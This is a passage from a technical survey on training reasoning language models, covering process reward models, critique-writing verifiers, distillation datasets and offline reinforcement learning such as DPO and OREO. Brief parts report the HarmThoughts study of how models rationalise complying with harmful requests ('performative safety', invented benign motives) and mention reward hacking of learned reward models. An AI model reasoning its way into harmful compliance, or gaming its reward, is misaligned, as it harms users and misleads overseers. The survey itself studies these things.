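In the best-of-8 test, the PRM trained on labels from Qwen completions scored highest, and the one trained on human labels scored below both PRMs trained on Qwen labels. Both the test and Monte Carlo labels give credit for right answers regardless of how the model reached them. The differences were small, and none of these PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

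Combining the two automatic methods worked better than completions alone. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which completions and the judge put the error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, which also used this filter, scored 73.5. Automatic labels can therefore produce a better PRM than the publicly available human labels.

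The researchers also tried requiring more than one successful completion before marking a step correct, but each increase in the threshold made the results worse. At least on their data, marking good steps as wrong seems to have done more harm than accepting some mistakes that were later repaired.

### Judges that write critiques

A PRM usually returns a number for each step, while a generative verifier writes an analysis before its verdict, so it can recalculate a result or look for a counterexample. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a critique of an olympiad solution claiming that every root of a certain polynomial except 1 had an absolute value below 1. The critique refutes this with the simplest case, where the polynomial factors as (r - 1)(r + 2) and so has a root at -2. It also quotes the faulty passage, gives the step number and rates the error as fatal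 because the rest of the argument depends on the claim.

Such explanations can help a model correct itself. Wang and colleagues had a Nemotron model write 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, then retry the 877 in which their verifiers had found a defect. The retries were right 71.2% of the time when the model saw only the locations of the suspect steps, and 76.2% when it also saw what was wrong and how serious the defect was.

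Developers can also train a verifier instead of prompting one. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge by reinforcement learning on step labels derived from verified final answers. A small PRM can also learn from a large judge's verdicts, which *SCAN* (2025) describes as distilling the large model's ability to detect errors. The small model will probably also miss the errors that the judge misses.

Model labels are cheap enough to cover every sentence of a large dataset. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how open models reason their way into complying with harmful requests. They defined 16 roles that a sentence can play, such as noting a risk, inventing a benign motive for the user or dividing a harmful task into steps. Two groups of four people, working on different traces, labelled 691 sentences from 13 traces in total, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. Claude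 Sonnet 4.6 then labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces for $22.38, or about two cents per trace. DeltaBench's human labels, which included corrections, cost about $15 per trace.

In its main text, *HarmThoughts* checks the machine labels by comparing how often each label occurs in the human-labelled and machine-labelled sets. The distributions were close, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.035 bits, where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum. But similar frequencies don't show that individual labels are right. Two labellers could each mark 100 of the same 1,000 sentences as noting a risk and have none in common. This matters because some labels depend on context. A sentence that calls an activity illegal counts as acknowledging a risk if the model then refuses, but as "performative safety" if it goes on to help. A stronger test would compare labels sentence by sentence, on traces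 that hadn't supplied examples for the labelling model's prompt.

### How many mistakes do verifiers find?

Verifiers that do well on older tests can do badly on harder ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger model that Zhang and colleagues released, scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake in solutions from ProcessBench. On the same task in Hard2Verify, the set of competition solutions from Pandit and colleagues, it scored 37.3, while GPT-5 scored 69.7.

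GPT-5 did better when it had to judge each step separately, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps, so a verifier that approved every step would get 50%. The Qwen model got 55.8%.

Weak verifiers failed mainly by approving almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 54.3%, but the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and wrong steps was only 18.4%. These figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Rewards from such a verifier would be nearly the same for correct and wrong steps.

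Even large models had difficulty finding errors in long traces. On DeltaBench, He and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo was the best at identifying faulty sections, with an F1 of 40.8. The best PRM scored 29.2. Reasoning models had no advantage, as o1-preview scored 27.0, below the smaller GPT-4o-mini's 37.8. Prompted critics became less accurate as traces grew longer, and most verifiers recognised calculation errors more easily than mistaken strategies. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, which is a problem for any plan to have a model supply its own rewards.

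The models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones haven't clearly improved on the best Hard2Verify results. Wang and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with GPT-5.4 and the original prompt. GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 (the harmonic mean of the two accuracies) of 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. The test has only 200 solutions, so the two scores are effectively tied.

Wang and colleagues then used a longer prompt that asked for specific, well-supported defects. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 with the original prompt, so the prompt's wording may matter as much as the model's age. A judge that lists distinct defects may also leave out steps that only carry over an earlier mistake, and Hard2Verify counts those steps as wrong. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but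 it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps.

Prompting a verifier to be more critical doesn't always help. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that a prompt designed to make verifiers stricter on ProcessBench didn't improve Qwen3-8B's results on Hard2Verify in thinking mode.

Wang and colleagues had more success with several judges at once. In one version, three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b list defects independently, and another model call checks and merges the lists. In another, the three debate their findings under a moderator that is given the debate but not the original solution. These juries beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points and cost between 8% and 16% as much as Opus. Wang and colleagues don't claim the same for GPT-5.4. Another advantage of open models is that the terms of use for leading commercial models generally prohibit using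 them in the online training of other models.

### Training without step labels

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and decided against them. Its 2025 paper on R1 gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, because model labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned reward model invites *reward hacking*, in which the policy learns to write whatever the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek found the models useful for ranking finished responses, but judged that the benefit didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

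Even for ranking, the benefit can be small. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test, their 72-billion-parameter PRM chose a correct answer 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an outcome reward model of the same size.

There is also a theoretical argument that outcome labels can be enough. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed dataset of trajectories with H steps each. Every step has a reward, but the dataset records only their total. The learner fits a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up, as nearly as possible, to the recorded totals. With probability at least 1 - δ, the error in estimating the value of any policy π is then at most, up to a constant factor,

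$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here |D| is the number of trajectories and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π takes an action in a state and how often π_off, the policy that collected the data, did so. If C is small, the learner can pass the estimated step rewards to any offline method that expects step labels. Outcome supervision then needs more data than process supervision by at most a factor polynomial in H.

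Those factors can still be large. The data needed for the same guarantee grows with the cube of H, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many trajectories.

Surprisingly, coverage of individual steps is enough. If π is twice as likely as π_off to make each of 20 independent choices, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole trajectory, but the ratio for each choice is only 2. Large errors in the step rewards could cancel out in one trajectory's total, but they will show up in another's if many trajectories pass through the same state with different beginnings and endings.

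That argument is much weaker for text, because a language model's state is everything written so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories, which can become exponentially harder to achieve as trajectories get longer. The theorem still holds, but it gives a useful guarantee for either kind of supervision only if the data contains traces close to those the trained model will write.

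The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. When humans label the steps, a trace that reaches the right answer despite a mistake breaks this assumption, and no amount of outcome data will show that the labeller objected to a step. The theorem therefore supports using outcome labels to get more right answers, but not to get sound reasoning.

Jia and colleagues also show that Monte Carlo scores can mislead when used directly as rewards. In one case they construct, the policy with the highest scores falls short of the best achievable reward by at least a third of the maximum. They instead recommend the *advantage*, which is how much a step changes the chance of success. If the completer solves the bare fraction problem 7 times out of 8, the first two lines of the faulty solution have an advantage of 0, and line 5 has an advantage of -6/8. Over the whole trace, the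 advantages add up to the final result minus the initial chance of success. A model therefore gains nothing by padding its solution with harmless steps, each of which would earn 7/8 if the raw scores were the reward.

Experiments offer some support for step rewards in training. *Math-Shepherd* trained Mistral-7B with PPO, using either a reward after every step or a single reward at the end. The model reached 84.1% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH with step rewards, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% with outcome rewards. For Llama 2 7B, step rewards beat outcome rewards by 2.4 and 0.8 points. However, the outcome rewards came from a learned model rather than the exact answer check used in RLVR. The maximum sequence length was also only 512 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether step rewards would help on the much longer traces of current reasoning models.

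PRIME, a later method, aims to make labelling and retraining less expensive. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), it derives step rewards from outcome labels alone and updates the reward model with the policy's own rollouts. This removes the separate labelling stage but doesn't guarantee that the reward model can find mistakes. The two EurusPRM models, which also derive step scores from outcome labels, scored only about 31 on ProcessBench when Zhang and colleagues tested them.

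## What do static reasoning datasets contain, and who wrote them?

Static reasoning datasets pair problems with worked solutions. People wrote the solutions in early collections, but models wrote the traces in the large sets that developers use now. Some developers train a model on its own correct attempts, while others use traces from a stronger model. Human solutions rarely show the search that led to them. Filtered model traces show some of that search but omit failed attempts. Many of the stronger models learned to reason through online training, so developers who use their traces benefit from online training that someone else ran.

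### Solutions written by people

GSM8K and MATH each contain thousands of problems with solutions written by people. The problems in GSM8K are grade-school word problems. NuminaMath is a larger collection of human-written questions. People write solutions for readers, so they usually present the argument that worked and leave out how they found it.

A problem from DeepSeek's training data, which the company reprints in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows what goes missing. The positive numbers a₁ to aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of

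$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

For which n is Sₙ a whole number? A polished solution takes three steps.

1. Each term is the long side of a right triangle with short sides 2k - 1 and a_k. Laid end to end, the long sides form a path that goes 17 across and 1 + 3 + ... + (2n - 1) = n² up. The shortest such path is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(17² + n⁴).
2. If Sₙ is a whole number m, then (m - n²)(m + n²) = 289.
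3. The only suitable factors are 1 and 289, so n² = 144 and n = 12.

The trace in DeepSeek's dataset also starts with triangles and a path. But the model then writes that the idea might not work because the vertical part of each segment is fixed, and it switches to Lagrange multipliers, a method from calculus. The polished solution presents the right idea in its first line, while training on the trace can also teach a student model what to do when an idea might not work.

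Developers often keep human-written questions but replace the solutions with model-written ones. In their first experiments for *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 answer every question, including those that already had answers.

People also edit reasoning traces that models write. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and the model's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To prepare the first training data for R1, annotators rewrote some of these traces in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of them in the same style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek cautions that this vivid style mostly reflects its design choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

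### A model's own correct attempts

In rejection sampling, the model attempts each problem several times, a checker compares the final answers with the known one, and the developer trains the model on the attempts whose answers match. This method doesn't need solutions written by people or by a stronger model.

A dataset built from a model's successful attempts contains more examples of the problems that the model solves often. If the model solves a problem half the time, eight attempts produce four examples on average. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts fail. Developers can limit the number of examples per problem, but that doesn't produce solutions to the problems the model never solves.

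STaR, a method from 2022, deals with those problems by giving the model the answer. If the model fails the fraction problem, the developer can add the answer, 14, to the prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it. The developer then trains the model on that reasoning and repeats the cycle with the improved model. Someone outside the model still has to know the answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that data a model generates for itself still needs curation, which is done by whatever decides which attempts count, such as an answer key or a program that runs code.

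### Reasoning rebuilt from answers

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trains a separate inverse model that receives a problem and its answer and writes the reasoning in between. It learns from the original model's correct attempts. When Korman trained it on these alone, it tended to ignore the answer, probably because the reasoning was so much longer. He therefore added a loss term that trains the inverse model to assign higher probability to reasoning behind correct answers than to reasoning behind wrong ones.

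Korman gives each rebuilt trace to the original model along with the problem, and keeps the trace only if the model then produces the correct answer. He tested the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, after online training had stopped improving it. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. On puzzles that the original model solved at most a quarter of the time, its success rate was 9% with its own reasoning and 45% with a rebuilt trace. On hard GSM8K problems, the rate rose only from 7% to 15%.

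Korman attributes much of this difference to the form of the answers. One way to make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 is 3 × 7 + 5 - 2, and that answer contains the whole calculation. A GSM8K answer is a single number, which shows far less of the calculation.

A rebuilt trace can pass the check by just stating the answer, so a more informative test is how well the original model performs without help after training on these traces. After training on rebuilt traces for new Countdown puzzles, its success rate on hard puzzles rose from 8% to 19%. Further online training on the same puzzles brought it to 23%, but the model trained on rebuilt traces was more likely to succeed at least once in 8 or 32 attempts. When the inverse model was used to choose answers by how well they fitted the reasoning, it picked a correct Countdown answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for majority voting.

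### Traces from a stronger model

The best-known distillation set contains 804,745 samples that DeepSeek collected while making R1. About 627,000 of them cover mathematics, code, science and logic, and the rest cover general requests such as writing and translation. To produce the reasoning samples, DeepSeek sampled several responses per question from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It used fixed rules to check some answers and had its DeepSeek-V3 model compare others with a reference answer. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

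DeepSeek trained its own large base model on this dataset as a step towards R1, a form of rejection sampling. It also used the dataset for distillation, by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on it.

Filtering by final answer keeps traces that go wrong and recover, but removes those that end in a wrong answer. A student model therefore trains on many expressions of doubt and changes of direction, but only from attempts that reached the right answer. The failed attempts could also have been useful for training, though not as examples to copy.

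NVIDIA filtered the mathematics part of its Nemotron post-training dataset in a similar way. According to Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote eight answers to each question, and the dataset keeps only the correct ones. The difficult questions that Lu and colleagues took from this set had answers averaging at least 32,000 tokens. s1K and LIMO are much smaller, with about 1,000 examples each.

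### Records of agents at work

Agent datasets can also leave out failures. Suppose an agent edits a function, runs the tests and sees two fail. It realizes it changed the wrong file, undoes the edit and fixes the right one. A developer who cleans up the record may keep only the correct edit and the passing tests. The record then shows the agent going straight to the right file, and a student model trained on it gets no example of how to respond to a failed test.

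Li and colleagues recommend releasing agent data as episodes that others can replay, including the failed actions, the retries and the success condition. These episodes also record the state of the environment, so a researcher can work out which action caused a problem.

| Dataset | Who wrote the reasoning | Size and trace length | How solutions were checked | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
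| GSM8K and MATH | People | Thousands of problems, with short solutions | Known answers | The search for a method |
| DeepSeek's distillation set | Mainly an intermediate version of R1 | 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens | Rules, or DeepSeek-V3 with a reference answer | Failed and untidy attempts |
| NVIDIA's mathematics set | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Up to eight answers per question, averaging 32,000 tokens or more on the hard questions chosen by Lu and colleagues | Only correct answers kept | Failed attempts |
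| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million traces | No check of the answers | Labels showing which traces are wrong |
| s1K and LIMO | A stronger reasoning model | About 1,000 examples each | Questions selected by hand | Breadth |
| Korman's Countdown set | An inverse model that saw the answer | At most one trace for each of 40,000 puzzles | The original model had to reach the answer from the trace | Reasoning without hindsight |
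| Agent set of Hao and colleagues | An agent | About 17,000 model-written tokens per accepted attempt | A model judge with access to a terminal | Rejected attempts |

### How OpenThoughts3 was made

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to decide how to build their dataset, settling each decision before moving on to the next. For each option, they built a set of 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the results over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

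The researchers first tested 27 sources of questions for code, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. Human authorship made no consistent difference. A language model wrote the questions in the best mathematics source, and student models trained on it averaged 58.8 on mathematics benchmarks, against 58.5 for NuminaMath's human-written questions. Combining many sources lowered the scores, so they used one source for mathematics and two each for code and science.

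The researchers then selected questions within each source. For code, they kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated most difficult. For mathematics and science, they kept those to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest answers. Compared with random selection, this improved average results by about 4% for mathematics and 6% for code.

The researchers then removed exact duplicates from the mathematics and science questions and sampled 16 answers to each remaining question, so the 1.2 million traces come from at most about 75,000 different questions. Sampling more answers to fewer questions worked about as well as using more questions, so it is an easy way to enlarge a dataset when good questions are scarce.

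The researchers then tested whether to filter the answers by generating twice as many as they needed and trying several filters, including having a GPT model check correctness. No filter clearly beat using all the answers, so the final dataset contains wrong solutions that aren't marked as wrong. For mathematics, the GPT check gave worse results than picking answers at random. One possible reason is that a checker rejects more answers to hard questions, which leaves an easier dataset. A trace with a wrong answer can also contain many useful steps.

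QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored 9 points higher on the programming benchmark CodeElo and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. QwQ and the student both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ's traces may have been easier for this student to learn from. The experiment doesn't show whether a student from another family would also do better with QwQ.

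| Decision | Better option | Average score | Alternative | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of code questions | Best source | 38.8 | Worst source | 21.6 |
| Number of code sources | 2 | 41.3 | 16 | 36.4 |
| Answers per science question | 16 | 36.2 | 1 | 35.0 |
| Selection of mathematics answers | Random | 41.6 | Accepted by a GPT model | 40.0 |
| Teacher for mathematics | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 |

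The source of the questions mattered far more than the filtering of answers. However, the researchers settled one decision at a time, which can miss combinations that work well together, and they used the same 7-billion-parameter student model in every comparison. They also did not test which data works best for reinforcement learning.

Decontamination removes training questions that also appear in the benchmarks. Guha and colleagues discarded a training sample if it shared any run of 13 tokens with a test question, or if the two had a similarity of at least 75 on this measure:

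$$100 \times \frac{\text{LCS}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

LCS is the length of the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other characters come between them. To test the filter, the researchers mixed 3,000 new questions with 3,092 benchmark questions, some of them reworded or reformatted. The filter missed 12 of the benchmark questions and wrongly removed 1.4% of the new ones. More thoroughly reworded questions could still get past such a filter. DeepSeek, which looked for shared runs of 10 words or tokens, acknowledges that its method can't catch paraphrases.

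The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model in the same tests. OpenThinker3-7B's lead on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is less certain. Guha and colleagues report 53.7% for their model and 33.2% for DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek measured 49.1% for its own model, which would reduce the lead from 20.5 points to 4.6. The two groups used different sampling settings, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

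### Why a thousand examples can be enough

s1K and LIMO contain hard questions that researchers selected by hand, and they have produced strong reasoning from very little data. Li and colleagues conclude that so few examples work only when the base model already has the skill.

The amount of text makes this plausible. At the average length in DeepSeek's distillation set, 1,000 traces contain about 5.4 million tokens. That may be enough to show a model that already knows competition mathematics how to write at length, check its work and try another method when one fails, but it is far too little to teach the mathematics from scratch.

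If that explanation is right, the results should depend heavily on the base model. DeepSeek saw this with reinforcement learning. Its early experiments on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models' answers grew longer but repetitive. The same approach worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Size wasn't the only factor, because DeepSeek later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

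Another possible explanation is that recent base models picked up the habit from reasoning traces in their pretraining data. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for the experiment above because it came out in August 2024, before the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without prior exposure to such traces, though that exposure could still help explain why small datasets work so well on newer models.

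When Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different datasets, OpenThoughts3 gave better results than LIMO and a version of s1K, and scores kept rising as they added examples. A thousand examples evidently teach a model of that size less than a larger dataset can.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-32B base model on its distillation set and another by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, code and science. Both results appear in *DeepSeek-R1*:

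| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% | 25.6 points |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 attempts | 60.0% | 83.3% | 23.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 2.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 7.1 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 17.0 points |

DeepSeek's distilled model scored higher on every benchmark than the model trained with reinforcement learning, and it probably took much less compute to train once the data existed. The reinforcement learning run lasted more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts per step, or over 5 million attempts in total. The distilled model was trained on about 800,000 finished samples, each used two or three times.

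But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of offline versus online training. The distilled model learned from a teacher with 671 billion parameters, about 20 times its own size, while the other model learned only from its own attempts. The two models also trained on different problems, and the distillation set included general requests as well as reasoning. A fairer test would use the same questions and a teacher of the same size as the student.

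DeepSeek also trained the two models differently, applying reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter base model but first training the teacher on readable example traces. In DeepSeek's large models, additional stages improved coding much more than mathematics. R1-Zero, which used reinforcement learning alone, scored 50.0% on LiveCodeBench and 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, while the finished R1 scored 65.9% and 79.8%. A better recipe for the small model might therefore have narrowed the difference more in programming than in mathematics.

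Later models of this size have achieved more with reinforcement learning than DeepSeek's run did. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, one such model, QwQ-32B, scored 79.5% on the 2024 AIME and 69.5% on the 2025 AIME, while DeepSeek's distilled model scored 72.6% and 49.6%.

Distillation has also improved with better teachers. Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-32B, the same base as DeepSeek's distilled model, on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528. Before any reinforcement learning, their model scored 85.7% and 84.2%, close to its teacher's 91.4% and 87.5%. However, some of the improvement may come from a higher token limit, since Lu and colleagues allowed their model up to 129,024 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek limited its models to 32,768.

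### The online run behind the data

DeepSeek had to pay to create R1's reasoning before distilling it. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero, R1 and the supervised data together took 147,000 GPU hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Creating the data took only 5,000 of those hours, or $10,000. The total excludes the cost of the base model.

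Someone who downloads finished reasoning traces doesn't have to repeat the reinforcement learning that trained the teacher model. This also applies to OpenThoughts3, whose teacher, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning, and to the Nemotron mathematics set, whose traces came from a later version of R1. Results from such datasets therefore can't show that offline training makes online training unnecessary, because models trained online wrote the traces.

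A student model also picks up some of its teacher's habits. Li and colleagues list how the teacher breaks up problems, expresses uncertainty and uses tools, and when it stops. Other traits may also pass through the data.

The supply of new traces depends on what the owners of strong models let others see. Some providers return only an answer or a short summary of the reasoning, and other developers try to reconstruct the hidden traces, as Wang describes in *TraceForge* (2026).

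## What can a model learn from a fixed dataset besides imitation?

A fixed dataset can teach a model what to avoid as well as what to copy, if it includes failed attempts labeled as failures. SFT can't use these failures, because it raises the probability of whatever text it is given. *Offline reinforcement learning* takes a fixed set of attempts, each with a reward, and trains the model on the difference between good and bad ones. In several experiments this has worked better than imitating only the correct attempts, but the gains vary widely between models, and penalizing failures can also damage correct reasoning.

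Offline reinforcement learning is older than reasoning models and suits robotics and medicine, where letting an untrained policy experiment would be slow or dangerous. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it fundamentally harder than ordinary supervised learning. One reason is extrapolation error. A method may overrate an action that isn't in the data, and nothing corrects the mistake because the policy never tries the action during training.

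Some authors use the term more broadly. Lu and colleagues also count rejection sampling, which keeps only the successes.

### The DPO loss

One of the most popular offline methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. Developers first used it to fit human preferences, but for reasoning an answer check can pick the pairs. If y⁺ is a correct solution to problem x and y⁻ is a wrong one, the loss for the pair is

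$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model made before this stage of training. Each logarithm in the bracket measures how much more or less likely a solution has become since then, and the bracket is the difference between the two. The constant β, often 0.1, scales that difference. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that number is small.

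At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of the correct solution by 10 and lowers that of the wrong one by 20, the gap becomes 30, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.05.

The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the correct solution had fallen by 10 and that of the wrong one by 40. The model would then be about 22,000 times less likely to write the correct solution than before training. DPO rewards only the gap between the two changes, so training can lower the loss while making correct solutions rarer.

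Answer checks make this worse. DPO assumes that the better response's probability of winning a comparison depends on how much better it is, which is reasonable for human preferences. But a correct answer always beats a wrong one, and no finite difference in quality gives a probability of 1. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* that minimizing the loss then requires the wrong solution's probability to reach zero, whatever the value of β.

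### Why whole-solution pairs teach little about steps

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness of DPO on reasoning tasks. DPO needs pairs of a better and a worse response, while reasoning data usually consists of separate attempts that each succeeded or failed. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the problem provides no pairs.

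DPO also spreads credit over the whole response. The log-probability of a solution is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and DPO gives each the same weight in the update. Sound steps in a failed trace therefore become less likely along with the mistake, as they do under the plain policy-gradient update.

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how to target the penalty better. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, which GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written and solved. Correct solutions that the trained model generated itself after a first round of SFT were about twice as data-efficient as those from GPT-4 and Gemini, apparently because they were easier to fit. But as the researchers added more of these self-generated solutions for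 the same problems, performance levelled off, and on GSM8K it got worse. Checking only the final answer doesn't filter out solutions that reach it through irrelevant or mistaken steps, so imitation reinforces those steps too.

When the researchers added failed attempts to the training data as ordinary DPO pairs, the model did no better than after SFT. They then tried a per-step version. They took eight wrong attempts at each problem and sampled continuations from every step to estimate the chance of success from there. They cut each attempt off at the point of failure, the first step where this chance was lowest, and used the shortened attempt as the rejected text, paired with a correct solution.

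With this change, the model performed about as well as SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems. Setlur and colleagues also prove that DPO on an idealised set of step pairs has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. The method requires extra sampling because it generates continuations, as Monte Carlo labelling does.

### OREO

Wang and Hao's method, OREO (Offline Reasoning Optimization), assigns credit to steps without pairs, step labels or extra continuations. It trains a second network, the value function V, alongside the policy. Given a partial solution, V estimates the expected future reward minus a penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

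The method rests on a condition that links the best policy π* to its value function V*. For the action a chosen in state s at time t, it can be written as

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The reward r is zero until the end of the attempt, so before then the right-hand side is the change in value that the action causes. An action that raises the value should become more likely than it was under the reference policy, and one that lowers it should become less likely. Wang and colleagues prove that if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation for every state and action, both are optimal.

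Training brings the two networks closer to the condition in four steps.

1. Before training, the model writes several attempts at each problem. Each attempt earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
2. At every token in a stored attempt, the value network predicts the final reward minus the charge for the tokens that follow. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction.
3. At the same token, the policy changes the probability of that token to reduce the remaining mismatch. The calculation holds the later tokens fixed, so that each token's correction has the same scale.
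4. A further penalty keeps the whole policy close to the reference model.

In one GSM8K problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. When a solution continues with "Betty now has $50 + $30 = $80", leaving out the parents' $15, the network's value estimate drops from 0.816 to 0.385. The network learned from many stored attempts which kinds of partial solution tend to lead to wrong answers, without anyone labelling that line as wrong.

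Monte Carlo labelling runs several completions from each step, but OREO has only one recorded ending for each partial solution, so the accuracy of its value network depends on how well the network generalises from similar text. The policy also doesn't follow the value network exactly. By the condition above, with the researchers' β of 0.03, a value drop of 0.431 should make Betty's faulty line more than a million times less likely. The researchers found that the policy's probabilities implied a much smaller drop, and on a harder problem the policy did not favour the correct step, but the value network did.

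DPO comes from the same condition but sums the terms over the entire response, which loses the information about individual tokens. To test how much this matters, the researchers trained a version of OREO that enforced the condition only for whole responses, and it did worse than the token-by-token version. Another version, which treated each reasoning step as one action, did about as well as the token-by-token version.

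The experiments compared OREO with SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need preference pairs. They covered mathematics and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which the agent has up to 40 steps to reach its goal. The table gives accuracy or success rates in percent.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B model | MATH, 1.5B model | GSM8K, 7B model | MATH, 7B model | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms |
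|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 73.4 | 48.3 | 82.5 | 46.9 | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 |

The ALFWorld results are the most informative about learning from failures. Copying successful attempts worked almost as well as OREO in familiar surroundings, but in new ones it brought little improvement, and OREO led by about 10 points, or roughly 14 of the 134 tasks. An agent that has learned which actions don't help may cope better in a room where the action sequences it memorised don't apply. However, these models were small, their solutions were short, and none of the baselines in the table was an online method.

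### PCL-Reasoner-V1.5

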